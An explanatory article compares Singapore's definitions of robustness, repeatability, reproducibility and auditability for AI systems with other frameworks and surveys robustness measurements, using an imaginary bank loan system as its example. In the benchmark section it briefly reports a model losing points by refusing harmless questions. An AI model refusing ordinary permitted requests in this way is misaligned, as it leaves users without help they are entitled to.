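# Robustness, reproducibility and auditability as transparency measures for AI systems, and how they differ from repeatability

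## What the four properties mean and where the definitions come from

Robustness, repeatability, reproducibility and auditability are properties of AI systems that developers, customers or regulators may want to check. A robust system works under bad conditions, a repeatable one gives the same answer twice, a reproducible one gives results that outsiders can obtain for themselves, and an auditable one is ready for an inspection. In 2020 Singapore's government listed all four among the measures that can make AI models more transparent. Transparency here means how far people outside a system's development can learn, and check, what it does and how its developers made it. In everyday English, people use the four terms interchangeably, especially repeatability and reproducibility.

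An imaginary bank makes the differences easier to see. It uses an AI system to recommend approving or refusing loans. An applicant fills in a form and uploads payslips and bank statements. A language model (a program that produces text word by word) extracts figures such as monthly income from the documents. A scoring model then uses those figures to estimate the probability that the applicant will fail to repay. The system recommends approval if the probability is below 10 per cent and refusal otherwise. A loan officer sees the recommendation and decides.

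Suppose an applicant enters a yearly income in the box for monthly income, or photographs a payslip so badly that half the digits are missing. The system is robust if it can cope with such faulty input. It is repeatable if the bank gets the same answer when it runs the same application again next week. It is reproducible if an outside team can get the bank's results using only the bank's documentation. It is auditable if its algorithms, data and design records are in a state that an auditor can examine.

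Some of the answers depend on how such a system is trained and run. In training, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. The bank's scoring model was trained on past loans and records of who repaid them. Inference is the use of the trained model on an input, here each new application. Training usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of the internal numbers and the order of the examples. These choices come from a random number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Language models can also involve randomness at inference, because they pick each next word from a range of candidates. The temperature setting controls how random the pick is. At zero the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher settings it sometimes picks another. With the temperature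 above zero, the bank's language model could read the same payslip twice and report two different incomes.

### Singapore's definitions

The grouping comes from the second edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (January 2020), published by Singapore's data protection regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC). The framework is voluntary guidance for organisations that deploy AI at scale. It lists seven measures that can make the algorithms in AI models more transparent, including the four properties. The other three are explainability (the ability to say how a model works and why it gave a particular output), traceability (documentation that links a decision to the model, data and processes behind it) and regular tuning (refreshing a model as customers' behaviour changes).

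Singapore still builds on this text. In January 2026 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which the law designates as the PDPC, launched a separate framework for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy. A briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, *Launch of New Mode AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, lists the 2020 text as the framework for "Traditional AI". IMDA updated the agent framework in May 2026, and it is still based on the 2020 text, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

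PDPC defines robustness as a computer system's ability to cope with errors while it runs and with erroneous input, and measures it by how far the system "can function correctly in the presence of invalid input or stressful environmental conditions". At the bank, a yearly income entered in the monthly box is invalid input, and a surge in applications on the day interest rates fall is a stressful condition. Robustness matters to PDPC because nobody can anticipate every situation a model will meet. A minor change to the input, sometimes too small for a person to notice, may therefore produce a senseless result, and PDPC holds that no model can be perfectly robust. The definition leaves open what "correctly" means when the input is wrong. Guessing the applicant's true income, sending the form back and passing the case to a loan officer might each count as coping, so the bank has to choose among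 them before it can test the model's robustness.

Repeatability, in the same framework, is the ability to "consistently perform an action or make a decision" in the same scenario. A later paragraph adds that the organisation itself does the repeating. PDPC sets no tolerance, which is the largest difference a tester will still accept as "the same" result, so someone still has to choose one. If an application scores 9.8 per cent on Monday and 10.1 per cent on Tuesday, the scores are only 0.3 of a percentage point apart, yet the recommendation has changed from approval to refusal. Counterfactual fairness testing, one of the practices PDPC recommends under repeatability, also fits the definition poorly. The bank would change an applicant's race or gender in the data and check that the decision stays the same, which is a useful test for discrimination but changes the scenario.

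PDPC defines reproducibility as the ability of an independent verification team to get the same results with the same AI method, working from the organisation's documentation. PDPC names no source for this definition, but the wording is almost certainly not its own. *Enabling Reproducibility and Meta-learning Through a Lifelong Database of Experiments (LDE)* (2022) quotes nearly the same sentence from a 2017 paper by Gundersen and Kjensmo on AI research, and the sentence also appears in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020). PDPC's version replaces "research team" with "verification team" and the original researchers with the organisation.

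The borrowed sentence rests on an assumption from science, that people write up their methods so that strangers can follow them. Researchers publish for that purpose, though they disagree about what "reproducibility" means. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), for example, makes no distinction between reproducibility and replication. A bank does not normally write up its methods for outsiders, and it has good commercial reasons not to. PDPC addresses this with the replication file, which lets a tester go through each step of the model's development. A bank that bought its system off the shelf can only ask the vendor whether the results are reproducible.

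PDPC uses "auditability" to mean how ready an AI system is for an assessment of its algorithms, data and design processes by internal or external auditors. A system can be auditable for years without being audited. In the 2020 edition, PDPC restricts algorithm audits, which uncover how the algorithms in a model actually operate, to cases where a regulator asks for one as part of a forensic investigation. Much of the work of making a system auditable is keeping records, preferably in one central log, of where the data came from, how staff processed and stored them, and what problems staff ran into. PDPC adds that this need not oblige an organisation to publish its business model or intellectual property.

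What a tester holds fixed, and what changes, differs from one property to the next:

| Property | Held fixed | Varied | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | The trained system and its settings | The input or the operating conditions | The organisation, often with the system's developers |
| Repeatability | The system, the input and the conditions | Only the occasion | The organisation itself |
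| Reproducibility | The AI method, as the documentation describes it | The team, and usually its equipment too | An independent team |
| Auditability | The system and its records | Nothing in particular; auditors assess the system against stated criteria | Internal or external auditors |

A system can easily have one of these properties without another. If the bank's system treats every yearly income entered in the monthly box as a monthly income, it makes the same mistake each time, so it is repeatable but not robust. If the bank has kept the trained model but deleted the data and notes used to build it, the bank can still repeat its own results, but nobody else can rebuild the model from the documentation.

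### Essential measures and costlier ones

PDPC does not expect an organisation to adopt every measure, and it acknowledges that even the most essential ones may be infeasible or too expensive for some algorithms. It recommends that an organisation identify the features of its systems that affect stakeholders most, then work out which measures would do most to build trust with them. PDPC considers explainability, robustness and regular tuning essential enough to be part of ordinary deployment, to varying extents. It also includes repeatability in this group when a model is hard to explain, as a substitute for explainability. Reproducibility, traceability and auditability take more resources, and PDPC suggests them for specific features or scenarios.

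The extra cost arises partly because reproducibility needs outsiders to do the work. Auditability may need them too, and the organisation then has to show them commercially sensitive information. Traceability produces large volumes of activity data that someone must store and protect. The supply of outside checkers may improve. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) reports that IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms on 14 October 2026, together with a testing guide for AI agents.

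Whether the bank should pay for the more expensive measures depends on how much harm a loan recommendation can do, and PDPC has changed its examples of impact. Its 2019 edition used bank loan processing as an example of a decision that affects a person less than a medical diagnosis. The 2020 edition replaced the bank loan with a product recommendation. Both editions also mention that if a credit rating leads one lender to refuse a loan, similar lenders may refuse too. A bank would therefore have trouble arguing that its loan system has a low impact.

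The essential measures also don't separate cleanly from the more resource-intensive ones. Robustness is listed as essential, yet PDPC calls adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail, resource-intensive and suggests it only for selected features. Repeatability is an incomplete substitute for explainability. The bank's scoring model might be simple enough for anyone to explain, but the system could still give two different answers to the same application because the language model read a payslip differently the second time. Checking repeatability also requires some traceability, one of the more resource-intensive measures, because the bank must keep last month's input and model version to rerun last month's application in the same scenario.

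### What the 2019 edition already contained

PDPC's summary of changes lists robustness, reproducibility and auditability as new measures in the second edition. This is mostly consistent with the first edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019), which named only explainability, repeatability and traceability as ways to make algorithms more transparent. Repeatability already had the definition and recommended practices that it kept in 2020. The first edition also covered regular tuning, although PDPC had not yet added it to the list. Reproducibility does not appear in the first edition.

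The other two words appear in a glossary of ethical principles, which PDPC compiled largely from outside sources and with the warning that the framework did not address all of them. The glossary lists robustness with security, under the principle that AI systems should be safe and not vulnerable to tampering. That principle is more about attacks than honest mistakes, such as an applicant filling in the wrong box. The main text of the 2019 edition is closer to the later meaning of robustness when it recommends testing whether a system "fails gracefully". Its example is a warehouse robot, which testers should try with varied obstacles and with workers in shirts of different colours, in case it has learned that all humans wear white lab coats.

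The definition of auditability changed more. In the 2019 glossary it meant that interested third parties could "probe, understand, and review the behaviour of the algorithm" through the disclosure of information. In 2020 it meant readiness for an assessment by internal or external auditors, with a caveat to protect trade secrets. A refused applicant who wants to look into the bank's system is an interested third party in the 2019 sense, but under the 2020 definition she depends on the auditors and on whatever the bank chooses to show her from its log.

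### How other schemes file the same properties

The newer wording comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, written by its High-Level Expert Group on AI and published in April 2019. The guidelines describe auditability as enabling the assessment of "algorithms, data and design processes", the same three things in the same order as in Singapore's definition. The minister's foreword to the 2020 framework mentions feedback from Singapore's participation in the group. The European guidelines put auditability under accountability, which concerns who answers for a system and its outcomes, but PDPC kept the wording and listed auditability as a transparency measure.

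*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, a July 2020 self-assessment questionnaire with seven requirements, keeps the High-Level Expert Group on AI's own arrangement of these properties. Its transparency requirement consists of traceability, explainability and open communication about a system's limitations. Reproducibility falls under technical robustness and safety, along with reliability and fallback plans. Auditability falls under accountability, along with risk management, and repeatability has no heading of its own.

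The group's definitions also differ from PDPC's. It defines reproducibility as the closeness between the results of two actions that have the same input and follow the same documented method. Reproducibility is therefore a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't require a separate team. The group is stricter than PDPC about audits. It defines an audit as independent and says outsiders should be able to audit any system that affects fundamental rights.

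The expert group includes auditability in transparency only when nobody can explain why a model gave a particular output. Traceability and auditability are then among the measures that may have to replace an explanation. In the same situation, PDPC turns to repeatability. The difference matters a lot to a refused applicant, because an auditor might discover why the system turns down people like her, while repeating the calculation can only confirm the refusal.

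Singapore's testing scheme has also moved away from the 2020 list. Its forerunner, PDPC's *Developing the MVP for AI Governance Testing Framework* (2021), had twelve principles in four groups (an MVP, or minimum viable product, is a first usable version). Repeatability and reproducibility were still separate principles, and PDPC grouped them with explainability as ways to understand how a model reaches a decision. It grouped robustness with safety and security, and put transparency with accountability under management and oversight. The scheme became AI Verify, which IMDA and PDPC launched as a pilot in May 2022. The current version, which also covers generative AI, dates from 29 May 2025, according to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

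That version, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI* (2025), has eleven principles because it merges repeatability and reproducibility into one. The joint definition requires that a system consistently perform its required functions under stated conditions for a set period, which engineers would ordinarily call reliability, and that an independent party be able to produce the same results from similar inputs. The stated purpose of reproducing an outcome or an error has also changed, and is now chiefly to help people find the cause of a fault.

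Most of the checks under the merged principle concern the organisation's own records, such as version control of code and data and logs of inputs and outputs. One check tests repeatability directly. The company runs the same input several times and sees whether the outputs fall within limits that the system's owner accepts. This supplies the tolerance that PDPC left out in 2020, though the party under test sets it. The check does not apply once the company retrains the model. None of the twelve outcomes under the principle requires an independent party to reproduce anything. In the closest check, a company that uses someone else's model tests the vendor's accuracy claim on test data that the company chooses.

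In AI Verify, robustness is a separate principle, while auditability is one of a dozen outcomes under accountability and requires version control and an audit trail. AI Verify uses transparency to mean disclosure to the people a system affects, so that they can understand the outcome, and places none of the four properties under it. ALTAI includes only auditability in its transparency requirement, as a fallback for systems whose outputs nobody can explain. PDPC listed all four as transparency measures in 2020, but whether that label fits is debatable.

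## How robustness to invalid input and stress is defined and measured

PDPC's definition of robustness comes from software engineering and is thirty years older than PDPC's framework. IEEE, an international association of engineers, published it in 1990 in standard 610.12, a glossary of software terms. *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness* (Shahrokni and Feldt, 2012) quotes the entry, and PDPC kept nearly every word of it, including the references to invalid input and stressful conditions. But IEEE had in mind programs whose rules a person writes line by line, and parts of the definition fit poorly with a model that learned from examples.

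In *Robustness of software*, Ladkin (2020) examined the standard's wording after lawyers for Britain's Post Office had defended its Horizon accounting system in court as "robust". He argues that because the standard defines robustness as a degree, asking whether a system is robust has little or no meaning. One can only ask how robust it is, and the answer would be something like "98 per cent" or "seldom". A bank's claim that its loan system is robust is therefore uninformative unless the bank also gives a number and the conditions under which it was measured.

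Ladkin also separates invalid input from mistaken input. In a hospital's database of body temperatures, −30°C is invalid because no living patient can have it. If a nurse measures 38°C and types 36, the entry is mistaken but valid, because plenty of living patients have a temperature of 36°C. Ordinary software can reject invalid input by checking its type and range. If the programmer declares that the field holds a number between 35 and 38, the program raises an error when it receives a word or the number 34. If the programmer widens the range to 33–40, the program accepts 34. With mature development techniques, programmers can guarantee that errors from invalid input never crash a program, and Ladkin counts the result as perfectly robust in the standard's sense, even though it would still accept the mistaken 36.

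By this distinction, a yearly income entered in the monthly box is invalid only if it falls outside a range the bank has set. If the maximum is 30,000 dollars a month, the form would reject an entry of 36,000 from an applicant who earns 3,000 a month but accept 24,000 from one who earns 2,000. It would also reject correct entries from the few people who earn more than 30,000 a month.

A learned model usually has no such range. The bank's scoring model does arithmetic on its inputs, so it accepts any number. Given a monthly income of 36,000 dollars, it may well extrapolate from the incomes in its training data and return a tiny probability of default. It also returns a probability for an income of minus 500 dollars. The language model in front of it accepts almost any text or image, and may produce a plausible income from an unreadable payslip. The bank can and should put type and range checks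 around both models, because they take little effort. It can also compare the income on the form with the income on the payslip, which would catch many of the mistakes that pass the range check. The bank has to test the models to learn how they handle the remaining mistakes.

Ladkin doubts that the other half of the definition, stressful conditions, applies to software at all. A computer can overheat, but two plus three is five at any temperature, and he notes that the standard for software in civil aircraft mentions only invalid inputs. He is right about a program's logic, but the loan system also depends on outside services. It may call the language model over a network and fetch the applicant's credit record from another company, and either service may be slow or unavailable on the day interest rates fall. Testers of AI systems count such failures as stress, and developers can design how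 the system responds to them.

### What testers change and what should happen next

A robustness test starts from a case where the right outcome is known. The tester deliberately changes the input or the operating conditions, which is called a perturbation, and checks what the system does. The definition doesn't specify what counts as correct, so the tester must decide beforehand. Shahrokni and Feldt narrowed 9,193 search results to 144 relevant studies of software robustness and found much on testing and design, but little on how to specify the robustness a system needs. They suggest that requirements could set several levels of acceptable behaviour, including graceful degradation, in which a system under strain still delivers part of its service.

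For the loan system, a specification might look like this:

| Kind of test | Example | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed input | A word in the income box, or an empty file instead of a payslip | Reject it, name the faulty field and ask again |
| Noise and misspelling | A misspelt employer, or a slightly blurred photograph | Give the same recommendation as for the clean version; ask for a new photograph if the digits are illegible |
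| Rewording | A payslip with "base pay" where most have "basic salary" | Give the same recommendation |
| Data unlike the training data | A self-employed applicant, when all the past loans went to employees | Pass the case to a loan officer and give the reason |
| Deliberately misleading input | An applicant alters a document to appear richer | Do not improve the recommendation; flag the case for a person |
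| Faults and heavy load | The credit-record service times out | Retry, then queue the case or pass it on; never fill in the missing figure |

Noise and rewording are the easiest to score, because the tester only has to compare the new answer with the old one. In most of the other rows, the right response is to decline to answer, which a test set of only answerable questions cannot check. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tests models on both answerable and unanswerable problems. It alters problems in seven ways, for example with typos, changed names or distracting details. Six of the alterations leave the answer unchanged. The seventh adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the correct response is that no solution exists.

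Testing with misleading input requires a different method from testing with noise. According to *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), people may alter the inputs to a credit model to get a better decision or to make the lender's model worse. Because a dishonest applicant looks for a change that works, a high score on a thousand random typos is weak evidence of robustness to fraud. The tester also has to search for harmful changes.

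The correct response to a fault depends on whether retrying can help, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) classifies faults on this basis. A retry may succeed after a brief timeout or a dropped connection, but it will not help if the provider has suspended the bank's account. In that case the system should pass the application to a person.

Handing an application to a loan officer can't always count as success, though. A system that did so every time would never make a wrong recommendation, but it would be useless. The bank should therefore report both how often the system hands over clean, ordinary applications and how often it is right about the ones it doesn't hand over.

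### The accuracy ratio and the worst case

The simplest measure of robustness divides accuracy under perturbation by baseline accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio for faults, changed data formats and rewording, and caps it at 1. If the loan system makes the right recommendation on 90 per cent of unaltered applications and 81 per cent of altered ones, its ratio is 81 ÷ 90 = 0.9.

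The division allows comparison between systems of different ability, but the ratio should be reported alongside the accuracies used to calculate it. A system whose accuracy falls from 50 to 45 per cent also scores 0.9, even though it is then wrong more often than right.

Averaging hides more. Imagine that the bank takes 100 past applications on which its loan officers agree, and makes three altered versions of each:

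| Version | Right out of 100 | Ratio to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90 | – |
| Misspelt | 88 | 0.98 |
| Reworded | 89 | 0.99 |
| Blurred photograph | 66 | 0.73 |
| Average of the three altered versions | 81 | 0.90 |

The respectable 0.9 combines results for two kinds of change that hardly matter and one that does serious damage. A worst-case measure shows that damage. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* uses the largest accuracy drop across all kinds of change, and applies it to problems that a model always solves in their original form. It labels the model robust on a problem if the largest drop is at most 10 percentage points, and labels the success spurious if the drop is 25 points or more. The loan system's largest drop is 24 points, so it would fall one point short of the spurious label.

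One can also take the worst case for each applicant. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes average success, the share of all trials that succeed, from worst-case success, which counts a task only if the system succeeds under every perturbation. In the bank's test the system made 12, 11 and 34 errors on the three altered versions of the 100 applications, so its average success was 81 per cent. Its worst-case success depends on how much the errors overlap. If they overlap as much as they can, 66 applications come out right in all three versions. If no application fails more than once, only 43 do.

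Neither measure distinguishes between kinds of error, so the bank needs to count them separately. If the system responded to 30 of the 34 troublesome photographs by asking for a better one, the inconvenience would be minor. It would be a much bigger problem if the system misread 30 incomes and recommended loans that people could not repay.

### Reworded, reformatted and noisy questions

Most published measurements are of language models answering benchmark questions, which are standard test questions with known answers. Early results showed large differences between prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 45 percentage points. That model is now very old, and later studies have tried to work out how much of the effect is real.

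Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini reword about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, five times each, and put the original and reworded questions to 34 models. Depending on the benchmark, the models on average gave more than one answer to between 15 and 30 per cent of the questions. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the rewordings than on the originals, and one did better. Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on the original questions, which would inflate the original scores. They also found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the internal numbers set in training), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate. Consistency means little without accuracy, because a model that always picks the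 first option is perfectly consistent.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of models' apparent sensitivity to the wording of instructions comes from the grading. Automatic graders often look for an answer in one exact format, or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to the options, and so mark some correct answers wrong. Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy was 28 percentage points under conventional grading. It fell to half a percentage point when another language model judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

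This is good evidence against the most dramatic figures, and it may explain part of Lunardi and colleagues' result, because they graded each model on its single most probable next token. But when Hua and colleagues had people check a sample of answers, the verdict on 27 per cent of the questions was not the same under all 12 sets of instructions. The average barely changed because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, which doesn't help an applicant whose own recommendation changes.

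Typos and stray characters do more harm than rewording in most of the models that Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested. They altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that kept the meaning and ran them on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each group of changes they recorded the drop from the clean score to the score under the most damaging change, averaged over the benchmarks. Four of the models show the range, in percentage points:

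| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the question | Added context | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The study's headline figure, a fall of about 21 per cent, matches the smallest Llama model's result with extra characters and is not typical of the other results. The other figures are probably too high as well. Romanou and colleagues ran each test once, so some of the differences are ordinary variation between runs, and picking the worst of several noisy results exaggerates the damage. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning, which may have increased its losses. However, step-by-step reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly, reducing its average loss from three kinds of word-level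 change from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The two large studies seem to disagree about whether these changes upset the ranking of models. Lunardi and colleagues found rankings almost unchanged, while Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the order of six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in 63 per cent of cases. The results probably differ because the studies used different models and measures. Lunardi's 34 models ranged from 24 to 87 per cent in average accuracy, so a loss of a few points rarely moved one past another. Romanou's six were closer together, and any swap counted as a change. A bank choosing between two similar models faces a situation like Romanou's, and should compare them on messy documents before it buys.

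The newest models do better, though not perfectly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 136 families of simple tasks, each with one original prompt and three close variants. Each model got every prompt six times. Besides average accuracy, the paper reports a stricter score, the chance that a model gets all four prompts in a family right four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average accuracy, at 97.8 per cent, and scored 92.4 per cent on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2 to 63.0 per cent, with about four points of the loss due to refusing to answer harmless questions.

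The stricter score mixes robustness with repeatability, because a model can fail it either on a variant or on a second attempt at the same prompt. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the variants account for nearly all of the loss, since its chance of getting a single prompt right four times out of four was 97.5 per cent, barely below its average accuracy. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model never got right, and half from prompts that it got right only sometimes. These figures don't estimate everyday error rates, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had got wrong.

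In the loan system, the bank should worry most about photographs. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, made up 73 per cent of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. Raising the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high increased its strict score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual tasks. If a photograph of a payslip is bad, asking the applicant for a better one would probably help the bank more than paying for more reasoning.

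### Faulty tools and stale data

A system that relies on outside services can also fail when one of them fails. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, placed a program between AI agents and their tools. The program could delay a tool's reply, withhold it, replace it with an error message or corrupt its contents. The researchers based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads in public software projects. Agents built on two open-weight models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks with and without the faults, and another language model scored their work out of ten.

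The average mark for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23, a ratio of 0.40. The larger model kept no greater share of its score than the smaller one. The test was severe and does not represent typical operating conditions, because more than 90 per cent of the faults were permanent once they began, and Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that public bug reports over-represent lasting faults.

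The more worrying result is that between 88 and 97 per cent of runs still finished normally under faults, depending on the model and the software around it. Even among tasks that the agents finished both with and without faults, the score fell by 57 per cent, so a bank that monitored only for crashes would have missed nearly all of the damage.

Other tests show the same pattern. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), faulty data and statistics reduced the accuracy of eight models on scientific tasks by 34 to 53 per cent, while their progress through the tasks fell by less than 4 per cent. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran five agents through 120 scenarios with 12 types of fault. The best agent passed 105 and the weakest 77. When agents failed, they usually used wrong information confidently and seldom crashed.

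For the loan system, a credit-record service that returns nothing is therefore less dangerous than one that returns last year's debts, because software can easily detect a missing reply, but an old figure looks the same as a current one. The bank should include plausible wrong values among its test faults, and attach dates to the records it fetches so that the system can reject stale ones.

### A guarantee for small numerical changes

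All of these tests cover only particular changes. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed into a practical guarantee in 2019, covers every change up to a certain size. It suits a model with numerical inputs and a few possible outputs, such as the bank's scoring model with its approval threshold.

The bank would make thousands of copies of an application and add a small random amount to each figure in every copy. It would run the scoring model on all of them and adopt whichever recommendation won the majority. This majority vote is the smoothed model. The random amounts follow a bell curve, and σ, its standard deviation, sets their typical size. If p is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning recommendation, then with two possible recommendations no change smaller than this radius can alter the result:

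radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area under the curve to its left. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 1.28 for 90 per cent and 2.33 for 99 per cent.

Suppose the scoring model uses only monthly income and monthly debt payments, the noise has a standard deviation of 500 dollars, and 90 per cent of the noisy copies receive approval. The radius is 500 × 1.28 = 640 dollars, so the recommendation stays the same if income alone is wrong by 600 dollars. If both figures are wrong, the size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Errors of 500 and 300 dollars give 583 dollars, which is inside the radius, but two errors of 500 dollars give 707 dollars, which is outside it.

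The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar applications largely overlap. Changing the application by 500 dollars, one standard deviation, can reduce the share of approvals from 90 per cent to 61 per cent at worst, so approval is still the majority result. At 640 dollars the worst case reaches 50 per cent, and approval is no longer guaranteed.

The bank can only estimate p from a sample. If 9,100 of 10,000 copies are approved, the bank can be more than 99.9 per cent confident that the true share is at least 90 per cent, so a small chance remains that the guarantee is wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, the bank could guarantee a radius of only about 1,600 dollars at the same level of confidence.

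Smoothing has more serious limits. It guarantees that a recommendation is stable, not that it is correct. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original model, so the bank would have to base real decisions on the vote and run the scoring model thousands of times per application. More noise can widen the radius, but it also blurs the differences between applicants and makes the recommendations less accurate. Because the noise is random, a borderline application might get different results on two days unless the bank fixed the seed or passed close votes to a loan officer.

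Most of the errors in the loan example also lie outside the guarantee. Someone who earns 3,000 dollars a month but enters their annual income of 36,000 is off by 33,000 dollars. A change in a payslip's wording can't be measured in dollars, so this calculation gives no guarantee for the language model that reads the payslip.

### Standards, guidance and the inputs nobody tested

The main international standards on robustness are the ISO/IEC 24029 series, which covers only neural networks (models built from many layers of simple calculations). Part 1 is a technical report surveying existing methods (ISO/IEC, 2021). Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, which check mathematically whether a network has a given property over a whole range of inputs (ISO/IEC, 2023). One property it lists is stability, meaning that the output stays the same across the chosen range. The analysis may prove that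 the property holds, find a counterexample, or be inconclusive.

Part 3 covers statistical methods. Voting on the ISO/IEC draft closed in April 2026, but it had not been published as a final standard by September. The draft's introduction describes statistical methods as a complement to formal ones, which is sensible because proofs become very hard to compute for large networks. If the bank's scoring model is a simple formula or a set of decision trees, the series does not strictly apply, although much of its reasoning does.

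Singapore's current advice on language models is more practical. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) is a voluntary guide to testing an application before launch. IMDA asks testers to check that the application behaves dependably with varied or unexpected input, including differently worded prompts, spelling errors, adversarial phrasing and questions outside the application's usual subject. It treats consistency separately, as whether the results stay stable over several runs. This is clearer than Kelly and colleagues' combined score because a bank can see whether robustness or consistency has failed, and therefore what to repair.

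IMDA recommends at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more effort on unusual cases where the risk is higher. It also advises testing the parts of an application as well as its final output, since the output can be correct even when a part is faulty. The loan system might misread an income of 5,000 dollars as 8,000 and still correctly recommend approval because 5,000 was enough. A test of the final recommendation would miss this error, which could lead to a wrong decision for another applicant.

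Testers can estimate a system's failure rate from a random sample, even though no test set covers every input. A form with ten boxes and 100 possible values in each allows 100 billion billion combinations, before anyone uploads a document. If the bank draws 200 applications at random from real use and finds no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than about 1.5 per cent of such applications. That figure depends on how many applications the bank tests, however many inputs are possible.

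Rare failures are much harder to rule out. Detecting a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, not the roughly 10,000 that IMDA gives. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is about 63 per cent. The higher figure strengthens IMDA's conclusion that brute-force testing may be impractical and that testers should add red teaming, in which people or programs actively search for weaknesses.

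The objection still fully applies to inputs unlike any in the sample, and to people who search for weaknesses the testers missed. If the bank's 200 applications all came from salaried employees, for example, the figure of 1.5 per cent does not cover taxi drivers. More random tests of the same kind would not help with unfamiliar inputs or deliberate attacks. Range checks help because they keep whole classes of input from reaching the model, and a formal proof can cover a region that no one could test point by point. For everything else, the bank needs a way to detect unfamiliar cases and refer them to a loan officer.

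## Why an organisation may not get the same result twice

A robustness test compares a system's answer to an altered input with its answer to the original. The comparison means little if the system doesn't always give the same answer to the original. If the bank's system changes its recommendation on 5 per cent of applications when staff run them again, a tester who misspells every employer's name will see about 5 per cent of recommendations change, even if spelling makes no difference.

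Counterfactual fairness testing has the same problem. PDPC lists it under repeatability, even though it changes the input. The bank can attribute a changed decision to race only if it knows how often the decision changes when race stays the same. It should therefore run each unaltered application several times and use that rate of change as a baseline.

### Decisions, test scores and training runs

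The bank can try to repeat a single decision by running one application through the same trained models again. It can try to repeat a test score by rerunning a set of past applications and comparing the percentage the models get right. It can also try to repeat a training run by retraining the scoring model from scratch on the same data. Success with one of these does not guarantee success with the others.

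The repeatability check in the *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, in which a company runs one input several times, covers single decisions but not retraining. Under another check for the same principle, the company should record the statistical distribution of a traditional model's inputs and outputs, so that staff notice if a retrained model diverges from the old one. That comparison can miss many changes in individual decisions. If the old and new scoring models both approve 70 per cent of applicants, their distributions of recommendations are identical, even if they approve different applicants.

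IMDA's Starter Kit recommends checking the consistency of test scores by running a test several times under similar conditions, at least on a representative part of the test set. It warns that an evaluation whose results fluctuate a lot may be too unstable to support confident conclusions. IMDA also notes that a language model used to mark answers may give different marks on different runs, so a score can change even when the system under test has produced exactly the same answers.

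A system's score can also be repeatable enough for most purposes while its individual decisions, which are what matter to applicants, change between runs. Suppose a system is tested on 200 applications, always gets 160 right and decides the other 40 as if by tossing a coin. It will get about 180 right in each run, or 90 per cent, and the score will usually fall between 87 and 93 per cent. Yet the recommendation will change for about 20 applicants between any two runs.

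### Random picks and seeds

The most obvious source of variation is that the software is designed to pick each next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model gives the candidates. Suppose a payslip is smudged, and the model gives the correct income, "5,000", a probability of 90 per cent and "8,000" a probability of 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1, the software reports the wrong income in one run out of ten on average.

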